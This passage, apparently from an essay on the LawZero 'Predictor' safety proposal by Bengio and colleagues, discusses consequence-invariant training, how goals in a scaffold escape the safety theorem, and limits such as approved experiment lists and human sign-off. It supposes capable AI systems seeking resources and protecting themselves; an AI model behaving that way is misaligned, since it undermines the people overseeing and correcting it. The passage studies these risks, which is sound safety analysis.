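Bengio and colleagues take seriously the worry that any sufficiently capable system with a lasting goal will tend to seek resources and protect itself, even if its goal is only to predict accurately. To address it, they rely on consequence-invariant training, under which a Predictor would gain nothing by influencing, for example, which data people collected next.

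The safety case excludes the goal of answering a question if that goal would give the Predictor a stake in what happens in the world. It allows such a goal in the scaffold, where people can read and change it, but the theorem about dangerous Predictors doesn't cover what the scaffold will then do. Designers could limit the scaffold to a list of approved experiments and a small budget, and require a person to agree to each step, which would leave it few ways to act on its goal. Fornasiere and colleagues think that removing any one of the three components of agency greatly reduces the risk, so these limits should help. They would also slow the research, especially if the best experiment wasn't on the list.

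How closely inquiry is tied to this danger depends partly on which account of inquiry is right. If considering possible answers is enough, a system could inquire using only the data it already has, without needing to affect anything else. On Daniel Friedman's account, an inquirer keeps to a plan, takes the steps the plan requires and rejects options that would interfere with it. The same features make a lasting goal dangerous in a powerful system. If he is right, the more clearly a scaffold inquires, the more clearly it has the kind of goal LawZero wants to keep out of the Predictor.
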